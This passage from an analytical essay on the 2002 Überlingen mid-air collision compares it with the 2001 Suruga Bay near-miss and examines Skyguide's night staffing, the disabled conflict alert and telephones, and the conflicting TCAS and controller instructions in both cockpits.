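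The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's short summary of its findings, *日本航空９０７便航空事故に関する調査結果について*, states that the main cause on the controllers' side was the order to the wrong aircraft, which prompted the 747's crew to manoeuvre against their RA. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* records that Japanese courts later convicted both controllers.

An anniversary article, 50SKYSHADES's *In 2001, two JAL planes carrying 677 in total narrowly avoids disaster*, claims without a source that ICAO took no action until after Überlingen. This seems right about the wording of PANS-OPS, since the chapter still left the decision to the captain in July 2002. But it does not show that ICAO had ignored a Japanese request. The commission's formal recommendations came too late to prevent the collision, and there is no firm evidence of an earlier approach, although Japanese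 officials may have raised the matter informally. ICAO could have learned of the case from the published interim report, but it is not known whether anyone there took it up before July 2002.

### The two encounters compared

| | Suruga Bay, 2001 | Überlingen, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's instruction | "Descend", addressed to the 747 but meant for the DC-10 | "Descend", addressed to the Tupolev and meant for it |
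| Start of instruction | 8 s before that aircraft's RA | 7 s before that aircraft's RA |
| RAs | 747 climb, DC-10 descend | Tupolev climb, Boeing 757 descend |
| Crew that followed the RA | DC-10 | Boeing 757 |
| Crew that followed the controller | 747 | Tupolev |
| "Increase descent" | 15 s after the first RA | 14 s after the first RA |
| Time from "climb" RA to crossing | 36 s | 36 s |
| Conditions | Daylight, good visibility | Night |
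| What separated the aircraft at the end | Last-second manoeuvres by eye; 747 passed 20–60 m below | Nothing; they collided |

The sequences match almost to the second. By June 2001 it was public knowledge that a crew at a major airline had obeyed a controller against a coordinated RA, and that the other crew, following its own RA, had descended too. The FAA had already warned of this hazard in AC 120-55A, an earlier version of its circular. A controller might unknowingly contradict an RA, it said, and the two aircraft could end up in a "vertical chase". The FAA therefore told pilots not to manoeuvre against an RA on a controller's instructions. ICAO could have put the same instruction into PANS-OPS without the Japanese simulator results.

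The captain's claim that he could not safely climb was still unresolved when the interim report appeared, because the simulator flights continued until February 2002. One encounter also could not show how often pilots manoeuvred against RAs, which is presumably why the commission asked the government to study the question. In 2001 the case could easily be seen as mainly a controllers' error, with better supervision of trainees and fewer similar flight numbers as the remedy. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) sets the controllers' actions aside and names "follow the RA" as the most important lesson, but it was written two decades after Überlingen, where the conflict with TCAS arose even though the controller had given the order to the aircraft he meant.

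## The Zurich control room on the night of 1 July 2002

The controller in Zurich had spoken to both crews within the previous 15 minutes and had both aircraft on his radar, whereas the controllers at Suruga Bay had forgotten one of theirs. But he did not act on the conflict until 21:34:49, after TCAS had issued TAs in both cockpits at 21:34:42. The delay was mostly due to how his employer had staffed the night and to the equipment that technicians had switched off. The amount of traffic does not explain it, because he was handling only three aircraft, which the BFU thought one person could generally have managed safely.

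### Skyguide and its night shift

Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, had succeeded the state-run Swisscontrol at the start of 2001. It took over a mature service, but the state no longer funded that service, and the company had to justify its economic performance. Germany had delegated the airspace around Überlingen to the Swiss, so a controller in Zurich was handling two aircraft over German territory.

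Skyguide was short of controllers, as was the rest of Europe. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management among European states, put the European shortage at around 12%. In Zurich the shortage complicated the rosters, and Skyguide held refresher courses once a year instead of every six months. The courses did not include comprehensive simulator training for emergencies. Controllers took the shortage as a sign that the company did not support them.

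On 23 October 2001 Skyguide adopted a safety policy that gave safety the highest priority and called for regular assessments of how changes to systems and procedures affected it. Skyguide gave this task to a new Centre of Competence, which had experienced auditors but had to build up safety and risk management from nothing. The company chose to develop the expertise itself, which took longer than bringing it in from outside. According to the BFU, managers at all levels basically accepted the new systems, but the company did not provide adequate resources for them. Skyguide also had an internal incident reporting scheme, but it did not work as a confidential source of information about errors because some controllers suspected that the company would use their reports to punish them.

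Zurich had once rostered three controllers at night, so that two were always at their workstations while the third took a break. By unofficial custom, the break was longer when traffic was light. The staff shortage then cut the roster to two, but the long break continued, leaving one controller in the control room for much of the night. The other rested in a lounge out of calling distance, usually until traffic picked up in the morning, and anyone who needed him had to telephone. Management had known about the practice for years and tolerated it, and nobody had assessed its risks.

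An independent audit in December 2000 had found no critical safety issues arising from breaches of regulations or directives. The night shift had no written rules to breach beyond the roster, so this finding offers limited reassurance about its safety.

Skyguide had written rules for letting one controller run a sector during the day. They required the supervisor to check the traffic load frequently, and they relied on him or a controller from another sector being able to step in quickly. At night there was no supervisor and no other open sector. A controller who wanted help had to wake or disturb a resting colleague, which the BFU thought he would be reluctant to do.

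The Swiss accident investigators and the Federal Office for Civil Aviation had both expressed concern about even the daytime procedure, after two incidents in which aircraft came too close under a single controller. The Zurich centre replied that the practice was common in Europe and elsewhere, but it offered no objective risk assessment, and the two sides were still discussing the procedure on the night of the collision. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), a study for Eurocontrol, describes the two incidents as missed opportunities to learn, partly because the experience and staff needed to put the safety policy into practice were lacking.

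### The incident of May 2001

The controller on duty was 35. He had trained in Copenhagen and worked there until 1995, and had held his Zurich qualifications since February 1996. Colleagues and supervisors considered him competent and unusually team-minded. He had been off duty for 22 hours before the shift, and tests the next morning found no alcohol, medicines or drugs.

In May 2001 he had let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation while he was working a sector alone. He had recognised the conflict but misjudged how much separation he needed for one aircraft to pass safely through the other's altitude. There was no second controller to catch the mistake. The company discussed the incident with him for thirty minutes and kept no record. It then added a scale bar to every radar screen to help controllers judge distances.

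The BFU saw no reason in this to doubt his ability, but it drew a parallel with the accident because both times a controller was working with no one to detect his errors. The remedy had addressed the misjudged distance, but he still worked the sector alone. On 1 July 2002 he also lacked the scale bar, which the maintenance work had removed from his screens. The BFU thought this would normally matter little, but that it made errors of distance much more likely for someone using two screens set to different scales, as he was that night.

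### The work on the sectors

Zurich's upper airspace had four sectors, each a block of airspace handled by one team of controllers, and Skyguide wanted to change how it grouped them in quieter periods. The existing division had proved awkward, especially after controllers began to separate traffic at cruising levels by 1,000 feet instead of 2,000. The change required modifying the flight-plan computer, which also affected the radar display and the telephones. Skyguide scheduled the work to start at 21:00 and last about six hours. It assigned ten technicians, five or six of whom worked in the control room.

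Two official instructions described the new sectors and the procedures to follow once the work was complete, but not what would stop working during the work. A memorandum of 25 June listed the affected systems and stated that controllers would have to work in fallback mode. It did not explain what they would lose in that mode or mention that the direct telephone lines would be off.

Neither of the two night controllers had read these documents, although the roster allowed ten minutes a day for such reading. The BFU concluded that this made no difference, because the documents did not contain the information the controllers needed. The outgoing supervisor told them in general terms that there would be technical work. He considered the details a matter for the system manager, who looked after the centre's computers, but the system manager did not explain the effects of disconnecting the main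 radar computer either.

At 21:13 the workstations switched to fallback mode. Normally the main computer matched each radar target with its flight plan and labelled it on the screen. In fallback mode a simpler computer without access to the flight plans drew the radar display, and the controller had to label new targets by hand. When he gave the Boeing a new transponder code at 21:21:56, the automatic label disappeared and he tried to restore it himself.

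The visual short-term conflict alert (STCA) was also unavailable. The controller remembered the larger minimum separation, but he did not realise that the alert was off, and the system did not indicate this. Most of the Zurich controllers the investigators interviewed did not fully know which functions were lost in fallback mode, because Skyguide did not train them in it regularly.

At about 21:15 the second controller went to rest, as usual, and one of the two assistants followed about ten minutes later. The remaining assistant could help with telephone calls and flight plans but had no authority to control aircraft.

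A technician asked the controller whether he could switch off the main telephone system, but the controller refused because he needed it. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, assuring him that the lines would be back in about fifteen minutes and that a backup system was available, and the controller agreed. The direct lines to neighbouring centres were off from 21:23. The centre's manual required a warning to neighbouring centres but did not assign the task to anyone, and nobody warned them.

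Skyguide had provided two people who might have helped the controller. A technical expert from the centre's management was there to coordinate between controllers and technicians, and stayed close to the controller's workstation. An extra system manager was also on duty. Nobody had told the controller why they were there. He took the expert for another technician, and he assumed that the system manager's shift had ended at about 21:00 and that he had to take over the system manager's tasks as well. The expert and the system manager assumed that the planners had taken care of everything, and saw no need to watch how he was coping. The BFU's findings also list a third colleague, a controller who supported the technicians, but its description of the control room mentions only two.

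Nobody had told the Centre of Competence about the work either, so its risk manager could not assess it. The safety policy, by then eight months old, required the company to assess changes of this kind.

### Two workstations and a late Airbus

A sector team normally has a radar executive, who gives instructions to the crews, and a planner, who compares the flight plans with the radar picture and warns the executive if separation at a crossing point is in doubt. That night one man did both jobs for the centre's whole airspace. He also had some of the supervisor's duties, for which he had no training.

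Planners work with control strips, slips of paper that show each flight's route, levels and expected times. Strips for the Boeing and the Tupolev had probably been in the control room since shortly after 21:11, but the controller could have found the conflict only by comparing them with the radar picture. The strips listed no common point for the two routes, and they no longer matched the aircraft's actual paths because both crews had since received clearances to fly straight to beacons further on.

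When the controller cleared the Boeing to FL 360 at 21:26:36, the Tupolev was already cruising at that level but was still under Munich's control. The Boeing levelled off at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called Zurich for the first time and reported FL 360. The aircraft were 64 NM apart and converging at right angles. The controller gave the crew a transponder code but did not notice the conflict. The BFU believes that if he had noticed it, he would have sent the Tupolev down to FL 350. This would not have inconvenienced the crew, since the aircraft's flight strip already showed a descent to that level after the next beacon.

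The controller was focused on a late Airbus A320 arriving at Friedrichshafen, an airport on Lake Constance for which Zurich handled the approaches. The Airbus appeared on his radar at about 21:30:52. He had set up the workstation on his right for the approach, with its own frequency, and handled the rest of the airspace from the one on his left, rolling his chair between them. Because he was using two sets of radios, he could not wear a headset and relied on loudspeakers and desk microphones. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called at the same moment. He often answered only after they repeated the call, or did not answer at all.

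Skyguide's manual required a controller to give undivided attention to guiding an aircraft to its final approach, because even a short delay in giving a heading can spoil the approach. The BFU therefore concluded that the situation required at least two controllers. Neither controller knew about the Airbus when the second one left to rest. But the system had sent the message for the Airbus at 21:11 along with the other two, and its strip was probably printed straight away. If so, the strip indicating that the sector would need both men was in the room a few minutes before one of them left. The investigators could not establish when the remaining controller looked at the strips.

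He then had to tell the tower at Friedrichshafen that the Airbus was coming. The backup telephone system was faulty, and seven attempts to get through failed. He asked an assistant for another number, which did not work either. He considered passing the message through Munich or calling in the technicians, and finally decided to have the Airbus crew contact the tower themselves. He did not know there was a mobile telephone at the supervisor's desk, and an assistant who knew about it did not mention it.

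From about 21:32:38 both converging aircraft were visible on the right-hand screen as well as the left, so the conflict was displayed wherever the controller sat. The BFU attributes his failure to see it to divided attention, under which people tend to see what they expect and miss what they do not expect. He was used to working alone on quiet nights, when the usual danger was too little work. That night the demands on him grew gradually, and he did not recognise that he needed help. He had no training in human error or in working as a team under pressure. The assistants had noticed little more than he had. One sensed that the technicians annoyed him, but assistants generally did not comment on how controllers worked, because some controllers regarded this as overstepping.

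This account of his attention depends heavily on four interviews he gave to the investigators. Radio, telephone and radar recordings support the timing, but the system did not store the picture the fallback computer drew on his screens, and no microphone recorded what people said in the room.

It is also uncertain what made the controller look back at the two aircraft. Johnson doubts it was a coincidence that the controller acted seven seconds after the TAs, and suspects that he overheard something on the radio. Little evidence supports this, since neither crew reported the TA. The simpler explanation is that he had decided what to do about the Airbus and looked back at the upper airspace.

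### Karlsruhe's calls

The neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe was due to take over the Boeing and had it on radar from 21:27:04. Its controllers also saw an unidentified target crossing from the east at the same level. At 21:33:24 their short-term conflict alert (STCA) went off. A controller alerted his supervisor and tried to warn Zurich over the direct line. Nobody had told him that the line was out of service.

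From 21:33:36 the Karlsruhe controllers tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone, and also used the priority button. They heard a busy signal at first and later a ringing tone, which fits the return of the main telephone system at 21:34:37. Three calls from Karlsruhe and one from Friedrichshafen registered in Zurich between 21:34:44 and the collision. The controller did not answer them. He was dealing with the two aircraft and then with the Airbus, and nobody had told him that the telephone system was working again.

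The agreement between the two centres also listed a public telephone number. Karlsruhe did not try it because, according to the BFU, there was no time. That explanation is not quite convincing, since the controllers spent over a minute trying the direct line. But the backup system that had failed in Zurich used the public network, so a call to that number might not have got through either.

Karlsruhe could in theory have broadcast a warning to both crews on the international emergency frequency. But the rules required its controllers to coordinate any such intervention with the controller responsible, and they could not reach him. The bureau held that they had done all they could. It argued that a broadcast would certainly have caused confusion and would very probably not have prevented the collision, especially as nobody knows whether either crew was listening on that frequency. The last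 point is strong, but the bureau's certainty about confusion is harder to justify, because a broadcast at about 21:33:40 would have come a minute before the crews received any TCAS warning.

### What the missing defences would have changed

The next table lists the main events and the distance between the aircraft at each one. The distances at 21:30:11 and 21:35:00 come from the BFU, and the rest are estimates based on an assumed constant closing speed of about 710 knots.

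| Time | Event | Time to collision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | Tupolev's first call to Zurich | 321 s | 64 NM |
| 21:33:00 | Visual STCA due in Zurich | 152 s | 30 NM |
| 21:33:24 | STCA in Karlsruhe | 128 s | 25 NM |
| 21:33:36 | Karlsruhe's first call | 116 s | 23 NM |
| 21:33:49 | Last instruction that would have kept separation | 103 s | 20 NM |
| 21:34:37 | Zurich's direct lines back on | 55 s | 11 NM |
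| 21:34:42 | TAs in both cockpits | 50 s | 10 NM |
| 21:34:49 | Controller's order to descend | 43 s | 8.5 NM |
| 21:35:00 | Aural STCA in Zurich | 32 s | 6.5 NM |

The aircraft came within the 7 NM minimum at 21:34:56, so the Tupolev had to be 1,000 feet lower by then. That descent takes a minute at the normal rate. Allowing another seven seconds for the controller to speak and the crew to respond, the latest time for the instruction was 21:33:49. The controller gave it exactly one minute later, at 21:34:49.

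Of all the equipment that was off, the visual STCA would have helped most. The Zurich system was set to give this warning 120 seconds before two aircraft at about the same level came within 6.5 NM. The two aircraft were closing at a speed that covered 6.5 NM in 33 seconds, so the warning was due roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, as the BFU also concluded. It would have appeared on both screens and left the controller nearly 50 seconds to find a solution and still keep the aircraft properly separated, in which case TCAS would not have intervened.

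The bureau nevertheless considered fallback mode good enough for safe operations, reasoning that air traffic control has to work even without STCA. Johnson likewise regards the alert as a safety net that controllers should not count on. Both are right about its role, but a centre that removes a safety net needs to replace it or at least make sure the controller knows it is missing, and Skyguide did neither.

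A second controller would have made the alert less important. One could have handled the Airbus while the other watched the upper airspace, with five minutes to notice that the only two aircraft there were at the same level. The controller saw no reason to call his colleague back while the traffic looked light, and by the time the telephone problem became apparent, it was too late. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide now used three controllers for the work he had done alone, and that the company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. The magazine also said the investigators criticised Skyguide rather than the controller. This is slightly too generous to him, since the BFU found that he had set his priorities badly and underestimated the effects of dividing his attention.

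With working telephones, the controller's call to Friedrichshafen would have taken moments, and Karlsruhe could have warned him. If he had answered Karlsruhe's first call at 21:33:36, he would have had only 13 seconds to understand the warning and give an instruction in time to keep the minimum separation. A later instruction could still have prevented the collision. If he had ordered the descent at about 21:34:20, the Tupolev would have been several hundred feet below the Boeing when the RAs were due. Any RA for the Tupolev would then most likely have been to descend, in agreement with the controller, because it was already the lower aircraft.

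It is less clear how much the two support staff could have helped. The extra system manager could have suggested another way to reach Friedrichshafen, and the technical expert was about to step in when the controller found a solution himself. They might have shortened the distraction, but watching the traffic was not their job.

Johnson sees the decisive failure in the lack of a risk assessment before the shift began. He argues that understaffing alone did not cause the accident. Too many controllers on a quiet night can also lead to boredom and mistakes, he says, so a company should match its staff to the demands it can foresee. He thinks an assessment should have identified the dangers of the maintenance work long before the controllers arrived. If they had known that the lines to neighbouring centres would be off, the second controller might have stayed, though Johnson admits that nobody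 can test this. He wrongly claims that the BFU never explicitly considered the missing assessment, which the bureau lists among its findings. As he notes, however, its recommendations on maintenance work do not explicitly call for one.

His argument is persuasive because the precaution would have been so easy to take. Both controllers were already on the roster and in the building, and the supervisor who briefed them could have asked both to stay until the technicians had finished. Minimum staffing rules would have had the same effect that night, but they would not have ensured that the controller knew which of his systems were off.

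One alarm in Zurich, the aural STCA, still worked. The main radar computer kept running in the background, with a direct connection to a separate loudspeaker, and triggered the alarm at 21:35:00. Nobody in the control room heard it, although technicians later found no malfunction. Johnson suggests that the controller was too absorbed in directing the Tupolev, which may explain why he missed the alarm but not why everyone else in the room did. It sounded only once, and nobody had to acknowledge it.

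The alarm came too late in any case. The controller had already told the Tupolev to descend, and he would have learned from the alarm only that the matter was urgent. He needed to know that the Boeing was descending too. His radar display updated every twelve seconds, and at 21:35:12 it still showed the Boeing at FL 359, close enough to its assigned level to look normal. The descent became visible only at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

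## The last fifty seconds in the two cockpits

The Tupolev's crew noticed the Boeing's symbol on their TCAS display at 21:33:18, at a distance of about 27 NM, 84 seconds before TCAS gave its first warning at 21:34:42. They spent that time trying to work out the Boeing's position and level, but nobody on board asked Zurich about it. Had they asked at once, the question would have reached the controller half a minute before his last chance to keep the aircraft properly separated. At 21:34:36 the commander said that he could see the other aircraft, and two seconds later he said that the display showed a height difference of zero.

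The Boeing's pilots had probably not noticed the Tupolev. They were on the frequency when its crew first called Zurich at FL 360, but the call gave no position and neither pilot remarked on it. At 21:34:30, when the aircraft were 13.6 NM apart, the copilot, who was flying this leg, handed the controls to the captain and went to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. The Boeing's display could show traffic up to 16 NM away, but the BFU could not establish which range the crew had selected.

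### The crews and their training

Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander, a 52-year-old with 12,070 flying hours, was flying from the left seat. His airline classed Barcelona as an airport in mountainous terrain and required two flights there with an instructor, and this was his second. The instructor, the airline's 40-year-old chief pilot, had 8,500 flying hours and handled the radio from the right seat. The navigator sat between the two pilots and slightly behind them, the flight engineer behind the instructor, and the copilot behind the commander. The other four usually flew together without an instructor, and his presence left the copilot with no task.

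The airline's documents listed the commander as the pilot in command, while those of the Russian aviation ministry listed the instructor. The BFU held that the instructor was in command. The voice recording supports this, since he gave the order to descend and the commander carried it out.

Everyone in the cockpit except the flight engineer had passed a Russian TCAS course between October 2000 and January 2001. The course had 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice aboard an aircraft on the ground. It included no computer exercises, and the airline had no simulator with TCAS, although Eurocontrol's training material called theory and simulator practice "complementary and indivisible parts". In the first half of 2002 the commander had made twelve flights abroad in aircraft with TCAS, and the instructor four. According to the airline, neither had experienced a TCAS event. The Tupolev's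 computer had stored a 16-second TA just after take-off from Moscow that evening, but the crew may not have noticed it because the aircraft was below 600 feet for most of that time, where TCAS gives no voice warnings in a climb.

The Boeing 757's captain was 47 and had flown 11,942 hours, 4,145 of them on that type. His copilot was 34 and had flown 6,604 hours, but only 176 on the type. They had flown together throughout June, several times on the same route. Both had scored over 90% in a written TCAS test and had practised RAs in a simulator in Qatar. The captain had practised them again a week before the accident. None of their exercises combined an RA with a contrary order from a controller.

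### From the first warning to the collision

The timeline below combines the BFU's account, the FAA's account, and the transcript in *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, a set of appendices to the BFU report. The sources differ by a second or two on some entries.

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; copilot away from his seat | |
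| 21:34:49 | | | Begins ordering the Tupolev to descend to FL 350 |
| 21:34:54 | Instructor: "Descend!" | | Still speaking |
| 21:34:56 | Commander pushes the column forward; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" | Finishes the order |
| 21:34:58 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend | |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'"; instructor: "He is guiding us down" | | |
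| 21:35:02 | Commander pulls the column back | | |
| 21:35:03 | Throttles move further back | | Repeats the order |
| 21:35:05 | Commander pushes the column forward again | Copilot: "Traffic right there" | |
| 21:35:07 | Instructor acknowledges the order | | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:13 | | | Reports traffic at "2 o'clock" and FL 360 |
| 21:35:19 | | Both pilots start to report a "TCAS descent" | Turns to the Airbus; does not hear the report |
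| 21:35:23 | Instructor: "Where is it?"; copilot: "Here, on the left" | | |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot repeats that it says "climb" | | |
| 21:35:26 | | Copilot: "Descend" | |
| 21:35:27 | Commander begins to ease the column back | | |
| 21:35:30 | | Copilot: "Descend hard!"; captain pushes the column fully forward | |
| 21:35:31 | Commander pulls hard; throttles fully forward | | |
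| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision | |

The controller's first order began seven seconds before the RAs, lasted just under eight seconds, and ended as they sounded. The instructor told the commander to descend while the controller was still speaking, two seconds before the TCAS command to climb, so he had already made his decision when the contradiction arose.

The RAs went in these directions because of a height difference of about 50 feet, though the evidence for that figure is indirect. The Boeing's flight recorder showed a mean of 36,005 feet. The Tupolev's recorder stored height only in steps of about 200 feet, so the BFU used a reading of 36,040 feet taken 25 minutes earlier by a ground station at Linz in Austria. The Tupolev's autopilot had held its height since then. By these figures, the Boeing was about 35 feet lower, but each aircraft's altitude computer was accurate only to within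 25 feet. Normal errors could have reversed the order, and the Tupolev's RA would then have matched the controller's instruction.

The Tupolev's TCAS memory shows both aircraft descending at the same time. Its descent rates lag slightly behind the actual rates because the computer derived them from height changes of 25 feet.

| Time | Distance | Tupolev, ft/min | Boeing, ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|
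| 21:34:56 | 7.11 NM | −155 | 0 |
| 21:35:04 | 5.48 NM | −1,072 | −377 |
| 21:35:10 | 4.30 NM | −1,871 | −1,462 |
| 21:35:18 | 2.73 NM | −2,347 | −2,640 |
| 21:35:25 | 1.40 NM | −1,920 | −2,370 |
| 21:35:31 | 0.24 NM | −1,841 | −2,392 |

The Tupolev began slightly higher but descended faster at first. From 21:35:04 to 21:35:23, the stored heights show it either level with the Boeing or one 128-foot step lower. Adding up the descent rates suggests that it was about 70 or 80 feet lower at 21:35:16, too little for TCAS to reverse the RAs. The Boeing then caught up because its captain followed the "increase descent" advisory, and the BFU notes that the height difference shrank when he did.

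When the aircraft collided, the Boeing was slightly lower again. Only its fin touched the Tupolev, cutting through the left wing near its root and damaging the fuselage. The Tupolev broke up in the air. The Boeing lost about 80% of its fin, became uncontrollable and crashed about 7 km from the collision.

### The Tupolev crew's argument

Three seconds after the RA, the copilot objected that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" Nobody acknowledged the controller's order during this exchange, so the controller repeated it more emphatically at 21:35:03. The second order ended the discussion, and the instructor acknowledged it immediately. The copilot's objection had probably delayed the acknowledgement and so prompted the controller to repeat the order.

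At 21:35:02, six seconds after the RA, the commander pulled the column back and the descent rate stopped increasing. The BFU considered that he might have been reacting to the RA or the copilot, but concluded that he was adjusting a descent he had begun too abruptly. The recorded data favour that conclusion, because the engine thrust did not change and the vertical acceleration rose only to 1.07 g, whereas an RA response calls for about 1.25 g. But he held the column back until just after the controller began to repeat the order, then pushed it forward again, which would also fit hesitation. The BFU believes the instructor probably pulled the throttles back at 21:35:03.

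In the transcript in *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, the navigator says that the other aircraft is going below them, and the instructor asks "Why below?" twice before ordering the descent. The navigator says it again while the controller is repeating the order to descend. He was wrong about the heights, since the Tupolev was itself about to drop below the Boeing. But a crew that expected the other aircraft to pass underneath had reason to question a descent, and nobody answers him on the recording.

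### The controller's words

The BFU criticised the wording of the controller's first order, which told the crew to "expedite" the descent because he had crossing traffic. It thought that "immediately" would have been better, and that he should have given the other aircraft's position, level and distance. In its chapter on the crew, however, it says that his choice of words and tone conveyed considerable urgency. Both assessments can be right, because the crew probably took the order as a manoeuvre to avert an imminent collision, but they could not tell from it that the aircraft were already closer than the rules allowed.

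At 21:35:13 the controller told the Tupolev crew that the traffic was at 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the Boeing was at 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. The BFU suggests that he may have reported the mirror image of what he saw, but does not rule out other causes. He also said the traffic was at FL 360, which matched his radar picture but was about 400 feet too high. Because the crew could see an aircraft on the left, the report might have made them think there was a second one on the right, at the level they were leaving. That would have given them another reason to keep descending, although nobody in the cockpit said so.

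The error's effect on the instructor is clearer. Ten seconds later he asked where the other aircraft was, and the copilot told him it was on the left. The BFU infers that the instructor had been searching ahead and to the right. As the pilot not flying, he should also have warned the commander that they were approaching FL 350, but he did not. The commander began to ease the column back only at 35,100 feet, too late and too gently to level off at FL 350, as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided 110 feet below that level. If the Tupolev had levelled off there and the Boeing's path had stayed the same, the Boeing would probably have passed just underneath.

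By then the controller thought the problem was solved. He had seen on his screen that the Tupolev was descending, and the Airbus crew were calling on the other frequency. When he turned his attention back to the upper airspace, the collision had already happened. He called the Tupolev three times between 21:36:01 and 21:37:17 without an answer.

### The Boeing crew's response

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the RA came. He had to fly the aircraft, look for the traffic and handle the radio, tasks that two pilots normally share. About two seconds after the RA he switched off the autopilot, pushed the column gently forward and reduced thrust. The push reduced the vertical acceleration by about 0.1 g instead of the 0.25 g used in TCAS calculations, so the aircraft took about twelve seconds to reach the required rate of descent.

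Nine seconds after the RA, the copilot was back near the pilots' seats and said he could see the traffic. The captain answered "yes". By the time TCAS announced "increase descent" at 21:35:10, the copilot was in his seat with his headset on, and he repeated "increase". The captain complied at once, and ten seconds later the aircraft was descending at about 2,600 feet per minute. A warning sounded for two seconds at 21:35:14, most probably because the aircraft had left its preset level.

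The Boeing's crew had still not told Zurich about the RA. The operator's manual required them to report it as soon as practicable, and they did so 23 seconds after the RA. The BFU considered that generally too long, but accepted that the pilots had taken the first opportunity. The captain had been busy starting the descent, and from 21:35:03 the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. Both pilots began the report at the same moment, and the copilot finished it. They gave their call sign as "Dilmun six hundred" instead of "Dilmun six one one". "Dilmun six hundred" was the call sign of their regular flight from Brussels to Bahrain and was easier to pronounce.

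The controller missed the report because the Airbus crew were calling at the same time on the other workstation's radio. The BFU doubted that, with 13 seconds left, he could have devised an instruction certain to prevent the collision.

The Boeing crew's report that they were descending could also have warned the Tupolev's crew, who were on the same frequency. None of them reacted, either because it was hard to understand or because they were under too much stress to grasp what it meant. The Boeing's crew could likewise have learned that the Tupolev was descending, since the frequency carried both orders to the Tupolev and the instructor's acknowledgement. There is no sign that they did. The RA sounded during the last second of the first order, and the BFU thinks the captain was then concentrating on the manoeuvre. He also had no position for the Tupolev, so he could not easily connect its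 call sign with the traffic he was avoiding. The copilot had probably missed these transmissions while he was out of his seat.

### Why seeing the lights did not help

At least three pilots, the Tupolev's commander and copilot and the Boeing's copilot, saw the other aircraft before the last few seconds. Conditions were good for spotting lights, with both aircraft above the clouds under a starlit sky. The Tupolev's commander saw the Boeing at about 20 km. The Boeing had red and white strobe lights, and the Tupolev had red anti-collision lights.

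The moon had not risen and the ground was hidden, so the pilots had no reference for judging the height or distance of a light. The Tupolev's crew could at most infer from the colour of the Boeing's wing light that its right wing was facing them.

The Boeing's bearing was also a poor guide. An aircraft on a collision course stays in roughly the same place on the windscreen, while one that will pass ahead or behind usually moves across it. Over the last five minutes the Boeing remained between about 31° and 46° to the left of the Tupolev's nose, and some of that variation came from the Tupolev's own turns. This near-constant bearing was a sign of danger, but the BFU points out that it does not alarm pilots. They sense a threat only when the other aircraft starts to look bigger rapidly.

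The BFU describes this growth as exponential, but its figures follow a simpler rule. The apparent size is inversely proportional to the time left:

$$\theta \approx \frac{s}{v\,t}$$

Here $s$ is the visible size of the aircraft, about 30 metres in the BFU's figures, $v$ is the closing speed of 365 metres per second, and $t$ is the time to the collision. The apparent size doubles whenever the remaining time halves. It was about 4 milliradians at 20 seconds before the collision, 8 at 10 seconds and 16 at 5 seconds. The Boeing appeared at least as wide as a full moon only in the last 9 seconds, and because it was night, the crew saw its lights rather than its outline.

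The Boeing's copilot called for a steeper descent about six seconds before the collision, and its captain pushed the column fully forward with about two seconds left. The Tupolev's commander pulled back hard in the last second. Both pilots were now steering in the direction of their RAs. The Tupolev's vertical acceleration reached 1.4 g, but the plane was still descending when the two aircraft collided.

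### Expectation, hierarchy and training

The recordings show what the Tupolev's crew said and how they moved the controls, but not why the instructor continued the descent. The BFU offers three possible reasons: the instructor may have had great trust in air traffic control, he may have doubted that an RA authorised him to depart from a controller's instruction, or he may not have known TCAS well enough to realise that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite RA. The BFU could not decide between these reasons and thought they might have combined.

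The instructor's expectations best explain how the descent began. The crew had been watching an aircraft at their own level and had just received a TA, which meant they should prepare for a manoeuvre. Seven seconds later the controller ordered a descent and mentioned crossing traffic. The BFU found it logical that the instructor accepted the order as the solution. The captain over Suruga Bay had likewise assumed that the controller knew the whole traffic situation. Once the Tupolev was descending, a climb would have meant abandoning a manoeuvre that seemed to be resolving the conflict. The controller's second order then confirmed the instructor's choice. But his expectations are a less convincing explanation for the later seconds, when the vertical speed needle was in the red and TCAS called for a stronger climb.

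Hierarchy helps to explain why the copilot's objection failed. The BFU inferred from the recording that the cockpit had a fairly steep authority gradient, a difference in standing that can discourage junior crew members from challenging a decision. The instructor decided without consulting anyone. The copilot spoke up first with a statement, then with a question, and again at the TCAS command "increase climb", but he never insisted. The instructor and the commander were the only two on board who had been trained in teamwork, and the instructor was qualified to teach it, so a lack of training does not explain his manner. Only four seconds passed between the copilot's first remark and the controller's second order, so even a more open discussion might not have changed the instructor's mind in time.

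The FAA emphasises training, writing that each crew followed the procedures it had learned, one obeying the controller and the other TCAS. This doesn't fully explain what happened in the Tupolev, because its copilot had taken the same course as the instructor but argued for the RA. Their roles may explain part of the difference. The instructor was handling the radio and had just committed himself to the controller's order, while the copilot only had to watch and listen. Experience of a real or simulated RA might still have led the instructor to treat "climb, climb" as a command rather than as another piece of advice about the traffic. In the transcript of the last minute, nobody mentions that the other aircraft might be receiving an instruction to descend, a possibility that simulator exercises could have taught the crew to expect.

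The Boeing crew's prompt response does not prove that their training would have been enough for the Tupolev crew. The Boeing crew's RA did not conflict with any controller's instruction, and their captain only had to begin a manoeuvre he had practised a week earlier. The captain over Suruga Bay had also practised RAs in a simulator, and he still followed the controller. Neither crew at Überlingen had rehearsed an RA that required them to reverse a manoeuvre a controller had just ordered.

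## The German investigation and the disputes over cause

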